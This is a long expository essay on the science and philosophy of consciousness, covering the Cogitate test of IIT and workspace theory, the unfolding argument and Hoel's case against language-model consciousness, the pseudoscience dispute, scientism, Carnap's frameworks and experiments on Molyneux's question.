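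A brain signal can sometimes replace a spoken report. Twenty years ago Adrian Owen and his team scanned a woman who was awake but showed no outward sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, adds that some later patients used these tasks to answer yes or no. If a patient's brain doesn't respond to such requests, it is harder to tell whether the patient is conscious. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* points out that researchers must check any other marker of consciousness against the reports of people who can give them, and asks how we could know that the marker still means the same thing after brain damage.

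### A test that both camps agreed on

In the Cogitate collaboration, supporters of IIT and workspace theory agreed in advance on an experiment, their predictions, and which results would count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results.

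The 256 participants did the same task while researchers recorded their brains in one of three ways:

- Functional MRI (120 people) tracks blood flow. It shows fairly precisely where activity occurs, but responds slowly.
- Magnetoencephalography (102 people) picks up magnetic fields outside the head. It is fast but less certain about location.
- Electrodes inside the skull (34 people with epilepsy) are precise about both time and place, but only where surgeons have put them for medical reasons.

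Participants saw one clearly visible picture at a time, for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a meaningless letter-like shape. Participants had to watch for two particular pictures. When these were a face and an object, for example, the letters didn't matter to the task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity due to seeing from activity due to doing the task.

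| | IIT predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about what a person sees | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front as well | The front held some of it, but added nothing to the back |
| What happens while a picture stays in view | Activity at the back throughout | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Lasting activity at the back, but only the first burst at the front |
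| Which areas work in step | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | The planned measure supported neither |

The researchers trained a program to tell faces from objects using the activity in a given brain area, then tested it on other trials to find out what information the area held. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back. When it used prefrontal activity for this task, it failed with two of the recording methods and barely beat guessing with the third, perhaps because signals had leaked from the back. Participants could plainly see which way the faces pointed, so if the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, that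 information should have been in the prefrontal cortex too.

Workspace theory did worst at predicting what happened when the picture disappeared. A blank screen looks different from a face, so the theory implies that the workspace should have updated. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but the planned analysis found none with a burst of activity at both the beginning and the end. The same analysis found ten such electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern.

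IIT passed the test about duration, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture lasted. Information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, even when the face was still in view. IIT failed most clearly on its prediction about connections. The theory implies that the links between brain areas help to determine what we experience, so areas specialised for faces should have stayed synchronised with early visual areas for as long as the face was in view. They synchronised only briefly, and at lower frequencies than predicted.

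### What the defenders replied

Supporters of IIT answered that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the areas might stay synchronized at lower frequencies. The shortage of electrodes is a good reason to repeat the test, but synchrony at lower frequencies is a new prediction that these results can't confirm.

On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* stresses that the first burst came when workspace theory predicted, however long the picture lasted and whether or not it mattered to the task. It also objects that an experiment with only visible pictures could not test the theory's central claim, which concerns the difference between seeing something and missing it. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the missing second burst, which both camps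 had agreed to treat as a problem for the theory. Members of the Cogitate team have since begun to study the difference between seeing and missing. In May 2026, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues reported in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* that they had identified two stages in an experiment where a video game kept people's attention occupied.

Neither camp has given up its theory, and the results didn't require either to. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness is found, because the theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly. A supporter can therefore give up a claim about the brain and keep the core, much as we can blame the thermometer and keep our belief about boiling water. Several theories also share some predictions. Certain rivals of workspace theory hold, as it does,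 that the prefrontal cortex supplies what we consciously see, so the results count against them too. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that Cogitate's more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists should judge a theory by how its supporters deal with failures over time, rather than drop it at the first one. By that standard, both camps now need to make new predictions that succeed. Owen and his colleague Melvyn Goodale doubt this will happen. According to Highfield, they think "grand" theories of consciousness are too vague to fail decisively, and they note that no such theory led to the discovery about the woman in the scanner. But she could follow instructions, whereas crabs and newborn babies can't,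 so researchers need some theory to decide what to look for in them.

### The next round of tests

Cogitate belongs to a programme of such contests funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons much more freely than in people.

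Another group is comparing IIT with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals. One of these, active inference, implies that what we are conscious of changes only when we act to reduce our uncertainty, such as by moving our eyes or shifting our attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this using an illusion in which a still dot seems to vanish against a moving pattern. Once the dot has vanished, participants either look towards its position or keep their eyes still while the whole display moves so that their eyes receive the same image. If active inference is right, the dot should reappear sooner for people who move their eyes. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the plan.

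Robinson and colleagues warn that organisers who want a prediction from every theory may end up testing something that matters little to any of the theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that each contest takes years and covers only a few of more than two dozen theories. Testing every pair would be hard, since even 24 theories make 276 pairs.

### Two devices that give the same answers

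Some critics think no such contest could support IIT. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the "unfolding argument", which relies on the fact that a network with loops and one without them can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

Suppose a device receives a series of 0s and 1s and has to show after each one whether it has received an odd number of 1s so far. We could build it from two units, A and B, that start switched off. After each input, A is on if either the input is 1 or B is on, but not both. B then copies A's state and sends it back to A in time for the next input. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, A is on, on, then off, which means odd, odd, even.

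We could also use three units in a row. The first copies the first signal. The second applies A's rule to the second signal and the first unit's output, and the third applies it to the third signal and the second unit's output. For the signals 1, 0, 1, their outputs are again on, on, off. The two devices give the same outputs for all eight possible series of three signals, and we can handle longer series by adding units.

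These devices differ under IIT. In the pair, A and B affect each other, so cutting either link would damage the pair as a whole, and the pair has some phi. In the row, each unit affects only the units after it, so phi is zero.

If an enormous row gave the same answers as a woman's brain, it would report seeing a ripe tomato whenever she would. According to IIT, she would be conscious and the row would not. But Doerig and colleagues argued that scientists have only reports to go on, and these reports are identical. If scientists believe both reports, IIT is false. If they disbelieve the row because it has no loops, they are assuming IIT instead of testing it. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

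### A dilemma for every theory

In 2021 Johannes Kleiner and Hoel extended the argument to other theories. As Hoel restates it, a test of a theory compares two things. The theory gives a *prediction* about what someone is experiencing, based on the workings of her brain. The experimenter makes an *inference* about what she is experiencing, based on what she says and does. The theory is in trouble if they disagree. Kleiner and Hoel then considered two possibilities:

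- Predictions can vary independently of inferences. We can then replace the woman with a system that has different insides and says the same things. The prediction changes but the inference does not, so they disagree. Since we know this before doing any experiment, the theory is refuted in advance.
- Predictions cannot vary independently of inferences. They then never disagree, and nothing could refute the theory. One example is the theory that whatever acts as if it is conscious is conscious.

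Hoel argues that even workspace theory is vulnerable, although it concerns what a system does. For any job that a computer can do, there is a shortest program that does it, and this program may contain no workspace. If a workspace theorist says that the shortest program is not conscious, we can use it as the replacement that refutes her. If she says that it is conscious, and says the same of every program that does the job, then the workspace is irrelevant and only the job matters. Hoel thinks Dennett made his theory irrefutable in this way when he wrote that global accessibility *is* consciousness, rather than its cause. But even if Dennett was right, an experiment can count against the claim that the brain achieves this accessibility through bursts in the prefrontal cortex, as Cogitate shows.

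One reply to the unfolding argument is that human brains constantly change as they learn. Hoel cites work by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, who showed that a fixed network without loops cannot stand in for every looped network that changes as it learns.

A simpler reply is that the same words don't always support the same conclusion. If you hear a voice in the next room say "My tooth hurts", you will probably believe that someone there has a toothache. If you then find that the voice came from a tape recorder, you will change your mind without needing a theory of consciousness. The row of units is not a tape recorder, but someone could have designed it just to reproduce a woman's answers, so its answers are weaker evidence than hers. Scientists can therefore test IIT on people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and then work out what it implies about the row. They may never be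 able to check that implication, but we accept the physics even though we can't check on Yudkowsky's spaceship.

This reply protects IIT from refutation in advance, but it doesn't support the theory. In people, loops occur together with the functions they perform, as Papineau's two candidates for pain do, so the evidence may fit a theory about the loops or one about the functions.

### Hoel on language models

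Hoel uses the dilemma to argue that today's language models are not conscious:

1. A language model doesn't learn while people use it. A gigantic table that listed a reply to everything anyone might type could therefore replace it without changing what it says.
2. A theory that counted the table as conscious could rely only on the table's replies. Nothing could refute such a theory.
3. A theory that counted the model as conscious, but not the table, would make different predictions about systems that say the same things. It would be refuted in advance.
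4. So no theory that is both refutable and unrefuted could count the model as conscious.
5. So the model is not conscious.

Hoel thinks this argument doesn't apply to people because they keep learning, which a fixed table cannot do. But a large enough table could list what a person would say after every possible series of events in her life, including anything she learned from them. Our row of units handled memory in much the same way, with a separate place for each signal. Hoel says that language models are much closer to such tables than brains are. But if any replacement that gives the same answers is enough to refute a theory, he still has to explain why closeness matters.

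The last step is weaker still, because it assumes that if a model were conscious, we could establish it with some refutable theory. This resembles the verification principle, except that the untestable claim is false instead of meaningless. Scientists have good reasons to prefer refutable theories, but that doesn't mean there is one for every fact. If the first four steps succeed, they show that we could not establish scientifically that a language model is conscious. Love reached that conclusion for a different reason, and did not infer that the models have no experience.

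### The grid and the blank wall

The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson had attacked IIT in 2014 for having absurd implications, not for being untestable. In an exchange of blog posts with Tononi, the main example became a flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Such a grid does nothing anyone would call intelligent, but its phi grows with its size, so according to IIT a large enough grid would be more conscious than a human. Aaronson still gave the theory some credit, because he thought that being demonstrably wrong put it in the top 2 per cent of mathematical theories of consciousness.

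Tononi agreed that the grid would be conscious. He asked Aaronson to stare at a blank wall and notice that he was still experiencing empty space spreading out in every direction. The parts of the brain that probably support this experience are arranged like a grid, so Tononi thought a conscious grid was less absurd than it sounds. Aaronson answered that we should trust a theory on doubtful cases only if it gets the clear ones right, and he considered the grid clearly not conscious.

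A theory can give us a good reason to believe something strange, as relativity did about time, but first we need reasons to trust the theory. An experiment on the idea behind Tononi's answer could give us one for IIT. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. The part of the visual cortex that corresponds to this spot receives no direct input from that eye, and there is less cortex for it. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) reason that if grid-like connections produce the feeling of space, there may seem to be less space at the blind spot. They ask people to judge the distance between two dots on either side of the blind spot, first with that eye and then with the other, which can see the region. The two rival theories in the contest predict little or no distortion, because the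 brain should correct for the gap.

Earlier experiments found little distortion across the blind spot, though they were designed to answer a different question. Abbatecola and colleagues were still collecting data when they published their plan in January 2026. If the dots look closer together, IIT will have passed a test that its rivals failed. That result wouldn't show that a grid can feel anything by itself, because every participant's grid is part of a whole brain.

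### Is "pseudoscience" the new "meaningless"?

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded at an event in New York in June 2023, where the Cogitate team also presented its first results. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* connects those results with his concession. Some journalists got the impression that IIT had won. The Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg says the neuroscientist Megan Peters was annoyed by reports that called IIT "leading" or "dominant" and ignored dozens of other theories. Her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a public protest.

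In the letter, which appeared online that September, more than 100 academics called IIT pseudoscience. According to the New York Times (2025), they objected that if every system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious, and that the Cogitate experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of the theory. The critics expanded on their objections in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* they argued that the charge exposed a crisis in the rival approach, which explains consciousness by what the brain computes. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examined the charge critically and looked for lessons for the whole field.

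Someone who calls IIT pseudoscience can tell the public to ignore it without showing that it is false. Carnap's term "meaningless" similarly let him dismiss the claim that an undetectable Jupiter was sitting in a cloud without having to argue that the cloud was empty. But calling a theory pseudoscience is different from calling it meaningless. The charge of pseudoscience recalls Popper's test of refutability, and Popper accepted that an unscientific idea could be true and might later become testable. The critics also understood IIT well enough to find its implications about plants hard to believe, which is a reason to think it is false rather than meaningless.

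IIT's critics are right that the Cogitate experiment did not test the core of the theory. But it did not test the core of workspace theory either, so this can't be a reason to call only IIT pseudoscience. "Pseudoscience" also suggests pretence, as when an astrologer explains away every failed forecast. IIT's supporters had agreed in advance on what would count against them, and one of their main predictions then failed in public. The critics would have had a stronger case if they had said only that IIT's central claim was untested and that journalists had announced a winner when there was none.

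## Can science answer philosophical questions?

Some scientists have dismissed philosophy as a whole. In *The Grand Design* (2010), the physicists Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow asked how the universe behaves and what reality is. PBS's *physics needs philosophy* quotes their comment that these were once questions for philosophers, "but philosophy is dead". They argued that philosophers had not kept up with science, especially physics, so scientists now led the search for knowledge.

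PBS replies that philosophers who study space, time and matter accept that they must take account of relativity and quantum theory. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold agrees with some of what Hawking and Mlodinow wrote, but thinks whether they are right depends on what we call "philosophy", a word that used to cover more than it does now. In the broad sense of the word, their own book contains philosophy. It argues that there is no point in asking whether a scientific model is real, only whether it agrees with observation. This is a philosophical claim about science that no experiment could establish.

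In *Newton's Flaming Laser Sword* (2004), the mathematician Mike Alder proposed a rule for deciding which questions to argue about, and named it as a sharper rival to Occam's razor. In its weakest form, the rule is that we should not dispute a claim unless precise logic or mathematics can show that it has observable consequences. The strongest form requires a list of those consequences and a formal proof that they follow. People usually quote the rule in the less careful form given by Wiktionary's *Newton's flaming laser sword*, that anything experiment cannot settle is not worth debating.

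When Alder was nine or ten, a teacher asked him what would happen if an irresistible force acted on an immovable object. He thought about it for three days and decided, without doing an experiment, that we can talk about two things in one sentence even if the world can't contain both. This is a good answer, since the question falsely assumes that such a force and such an object can exist together.

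### Meaning, knowledge and time

People who say that science has replaced philosophy may be making any of three claims:

- Only testable questions have a meaning.
- Only science gives us knowledge.
- Only testable questions are worth our time.

We can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a physicist may understand what it would mean for everything to shrink to half its size overnight, and still think that nobody should spend a career studying it. The usual objections also succeed against only some of the claims.

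| Objection | Against the claim about meaning? | Against the claim about knowledge? | Against the claim about time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment could establish the claim itself | Yes, unless it is only a definition | Yes | No, because we can follow a rule without debating it |
| We understand some claims that nobody can test | Yes | No | No |
| A woman knows that she has a headache without doing any science | No | Yes | No |
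| We have to act on some questions before anyone can test them | No | No | Yes |

The claim about time withstands most of these objections because it is a judgment of value. *Commentary on a hard problem thought experiment*, a short reply to a post about which of two machines is conscious, adopts it for this reason. It advises, "Forget about attributions of meaningless and all that stuff", and recommends calling such questions fruitless instead. Time spent on them could go into building the machines or studying the brain.

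This is often good advice. A philosopher once told Alder that machines, unlike people, cannot make mistakes. Alder replied that his program for reading handwritten digits kept taking a 5 for a 3. The philosopher said that these weren't *real* mistakes, because the program was only doing what it had to do. They argued for hours, although they agreed about everything the program did. The philosopher could have shortened the argument by saying what would distinguish a real mistake from the other kind.

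But a judgment of value needs reasons, and being untestable isn't always a good enough reason to drop a question. Alder would not discuss whether cats have rights until someone had defined "right" precisely, preferably in algebra. Meanwhile, legislators have to decide what people may do to cats. Alder admitted that anyone who followed the rule strictly would have no opinions on politics or religion, and that it should be used "very cautiously" because it cuts out almost everything.

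We also can't always tell in advance which questions will become testable. Alder's own history of geometry shows this. Euclid assumed that through any point exactly one line runs parallel to a given line, and for centuries mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions. In the 19th century János Bolyai and others denied it, looked for a contradiction, and found consistent new geometries instead. Carl Friedrich Gauss then suggested measuring the angles of a triangle between three mountain peaks. If they added up to 180 degrees, space was flat, at least within the precision of the instruments.

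Alder rightly concludes that reason alone can't tell us the shape of space. But the measurement made sense only once mathematicians had worked out, by reasoning, what a curved space would be like. If they had refused to think about parallel lines until someone proposed an experiment, nobody would have known what to measure.

### The only knowledge or the best?

Critics usually call the claim about knowledge "scientism". The philosopher Moti Mizrahi accepts the label but defends a weaker claim. In 2017 Mizrahi distinguished strong scientism, which says that scientific knowledge is the only knowledge we have, from weak scientism, which says that it is the best. Mizrahi supports the weak form by arguing that scientists publish more than scholars in other fields and are cited more often, and that scientific theories are better at explaining, predicting and controlling things.

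The number of publications is poor evidence that scientific knowledge is "best", since a thousand papers may repeat one finding or one mistake. Success at prediction and control is much better evidence, but it judges knowledge by the sciences' own aims. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to boil a crab alive isn't trying to predict anything. Which knowledge is best therefore depends partly on what we want to know, so weak scientism relies on a value judgment, as the claim about time does.

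The Dutch philosopher Rik Peels and other critics argue that science depends on knowledge from outside science. A chemist has to see the number on a thermometer, remember it while she writes it down, and trust her colleagues to have done the same. If seeing and remembering gave her no knowledge until scientists had approved them, scientists could never have started. One could reply that science corrects these sources, as psychologists did when they showed how unreliable memory can be, but those psychologists had to rely on their own eyes and memories.

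This is a strong argument against the view that only science gives knowledge. It is less effective against weak scientism, because a method can be more reliable than the materials it starts from. For example, the average of many rough measurements is usually more accurate than any one of them.

### Carnap's frameworks

Carnap had once called the dispute between realists and idealists meaningless, but in his 1950 essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* he proposed a useful question that such disputes could be about. He began with the idea of a framework, a way of talking about some kind of thing, together with rules for answering questions about it. He called questions asked within a framework internal. Within the framework of physical objects, for example, we can ask whether there is a sheet of paper on the desk and find out by looking. Within the framework of numbers, we can ask whether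 there is a prime number greater than 100 and calculate that 101 is one.

An example such as 101 doesn't answer a philosopher who asks whether there are *really* any numbers. Carnap called this question external, because it is about the framework as a whole. He thought it had no true or false answer, since the rules for finding answers belong to the framework. But we can replace it with the practical question of whether to talk about numbers at all, and answer that by considering how simple and useful this way of talking is.

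We can treat "Are there qualia?" the same way. Suppose we adopt a framework in which experiences have felt characters, and people's comparisons count as evidence about those characters. Tye's customer in the paint store says that the turquoise patch and the brown patch look different to her. It follows that her experiences differ in qualia, so there are qualia. If someone still asks whether there are really any, Carnap would suggest asking whether psychologists do better with or without the word.

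That is a sensible way to handle disputes that arise because "qualia" has several senses, but it fits illusionism less well. Frankish claims that introspection misrepresents what happens in the brain, and this could be false even if his vocabulary turned out to be convenient. Sailors, for example, can navigate by treating the stars as points on a turning sphere, although there is no such sphere.

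Quine objected that Carnap had no good way to separate choosing a language from accepting a theory. Carnap's distinction relied on another, which Quine also rejected, between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements whose truth depends on the facts. Physicists accepted electrons because a theory with electrons was simpler and explained more. Carnap thought such advantages could only be reasons to adopt a framework. But if they give us reason to believe in electrons, they could also give us reason to believe in numbers or qualia.

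On Quine's view, asking whether there are qualia means asking whether our best theory of the world has to include them. This describes the dispute between Frankish and Chalmers better, and it makes their question continuous with science, although no single experiment will answer it. It doesn't tell us who is right, because a theory has to explain the evidence, and Frankish and Chalmers disagree about whether the evidence includes the fact that people feel pain.

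### The cube and the sphere

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish politician, wrote to Locke about a man who was born blind and had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke thought not, while the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought he could.

Molyneux's question is supposed to reveal how sight and touch are related. Schwenkler offers two comparisons in *Do things look the way they feel?*. Anyone who can say which of two sounds lasts longer should also be able to say whether a sound lasts longer than a flash of light, because duration seems to be the same in hearing and sight. But we can't tell how a banana tastes by looking at it, and have to learn the connection by eating one. The question is whether shape is like duration or like the taste of a banana.

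Richard Held and colleagues tried to answer it with an experiment published in 2011. They worked with Project Prakash, which finds and treats children in India who are blind from curable causes. The five participants were aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before treatment, they could tell light from dark but could not see shapes.

Held and colleagues tested them within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, using 20 pairs of shapes that looked like toy building blocks. Each participant examined one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent.

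| How they examined the first shape | How they examined the pair | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Touch | 98% |
| Sight | Sight | 92% |
| Touch | Sight | 58% |

Three of the participants took the touch-to-sight test again with new shapes, between five days and almost five months after the first attempt. Their scores had risen to around 80 per cent without any training, according to *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2024). Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is "likely negative", and that people quickly learn the connection between touch and sight from ordinary experience.

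The main objection is that the participants may not have seen the shapes well enough. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, points out that they could have matched one seen shape with another by crude cues, such as a rough outline. We can use such cues to tell two distant objects apart without making out what either is. To compare a seen shape with a felt one, the participants needed to see its form in three dimensions. In a related study, three newly sighted people looked at shaded pictures of cubes and pyramids and reported a separate object for each face. Schwenkler suggests repeating Held's experiment with rotating objects or flat figures, which newly sighted people seem to see better.

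A success could also mislead us. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* notes that, on the usual reading of the question, the man isn't allowed to work out the answer. But if he remembered that only the cube had corners, and then saw corners on one of the objects, he might infer the right answer without recognising a shape.

Later studies have found faster learning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, followed a Tibetan girl who reached accurately for objects 24 minutes after she first saw. The next day she still couldn't recognise by sight an object she had only seen before. On the third day she could, and she could also recognise by sight an object she had only held. Touch therefore began to help her on the same day that her sight became good enough to match objects on its own, as we would expect if Schwenkler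 is right. But she had spent two days seeing and touching things together, so she may have learned the connection in that time.

The same doubt applies to two boys in Ethiopia who were born with cataracts in both eyes. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that four or five days after surgery, each boy matched wooden shapes he felt with ones he saw in nine trials out of ten. Maimon and colleagues think such rapid improvement shows that sight and touch are connected from birth, whereas Held and colleagues had taken a similar improvement as evidence of learning. More tests a few days after surgery won't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect people to do well by then.

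Researchers can control an animal's experience much more strictly. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in complete darkness and left each one for a day with either smooth or bumpy cubes. Young chicks tend to approach what they already know. The researchers then turned on the light and measured how long each chick stayed near a smooth cube and near a bumpy one, neither of which it could touch. Chicks that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of this time near the smooth one, compared with 45 per cent for chicks that had lived with bumpy cubes.

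This is the best evidence so far that touch can guide sight from the first moment of seeing, at least in chickens. The difference is modest and comes from 72 of the 103 chicks, because the rest never approached either cube. The chicks also had to distinguish smooth from bumpy, which may be easier than telling a cube from a sphere. Chicks can walk and see well soon after they hatch, so human babies may differ.

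Held's experiment answered a factual question. Five people who had just gained their sight could not match the shapes they felt with the shapes they saw, and at least three of them soon learned to. Whether they failed because of poor eyesight is also a factual question, and a better experiment could answer it. But philosophers wanted to know whether sight and touch present shape in the same way, and to answer that from the test scores, we also need an argument that connects the two.

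*Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* argues that we can learn little from the scores about people who have always been able to see. The parts of the brain that recognise a shape from different angles develop badly without early visual experience. One man lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later. More than a decade after that, he still couldn't match solid shapes seen from different angles. So newly sighted people might fail the test even if sight and touch present shape in the same way to most of us. They might also pass when the two senses present it differently, because a connection in the brain could make seeing a square automatically bring to mind how a square feels. The person could still reasonably doubt that the seen and felt shapes were the same.

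Alder asks for both an experiment and a proof that connects the observations with the claim. Molyneux's question should have been an ideal case for his rule because it comes with its own experiment, but much of the debate since 2011 has been about the connection. Philosophers and psychologists have had to work out what each result would show, and their objections have led to proposals for better tests.

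### What people think science cannot explain

In 1975 the American senator William Proxmire gave the psychologist Elaine Hatfield a mock award for wasting public money on research into love. Many people seem to share his feeling that some parts of the mind are not for scientists. In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) investigated which parts people feel this way about, and why.

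In the first of their six studies, 317 people recruited online considered 46 mental phenomena, including falling in love, reaching for objects and having headaches. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one, and how uncomfortable the idea made them. Each person then rated all 46 for one other feature, such as how complex they were or whether people have conscious control over them.

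The more people agreed that a phenomenon involves a feeling only the person who has it can know, the less they thought science could explain it. This was the best predictor, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 46 items. People also had more doubts that science could explain things that only humans do and things under conscious control. Complexity made almost no difference (−0.06), so people weren't simply assuming that complicated things are beyond science.

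In a second study, with 218 people, Gottlieb and Lombrozo separated the feeling of an experience from its privacy. People's doubts depended most on whether they thought only the person herself could truly know she was having the experience. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether the experience felt like something made no further difference. The separation is rough, because people who rated a phenomenon high on one usually rated it high on the other. Still, the result suggests that people's doubts are closer to Love's argument about first-person knowledge than to the hard problem.

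Gottlieb and Lombrozo later doubled the number of phenomena to 92, then repeated that study with 299 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Both times, people were again more likely to doubt that science could explain a phenomenon if they thought it involved private knowledge or conscious control, or made humans exceptional. But the average rating for whether science could explain these phenomena was about 4.8 in both groups, slightly above the middle of the scale.

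These ratings don't measure what science can explain, and people may not have reached them by thinking about science. In the first study, the phenomena that people thought science couldn't explain were nearly always ones they didn't want it to explain. Gottlieb and Lombrozo couldn't determine whether the discomfort caused the doubt or the reverse. Students who had taken more psychology courses (the average was four) were no more confident that science could explain the mind.
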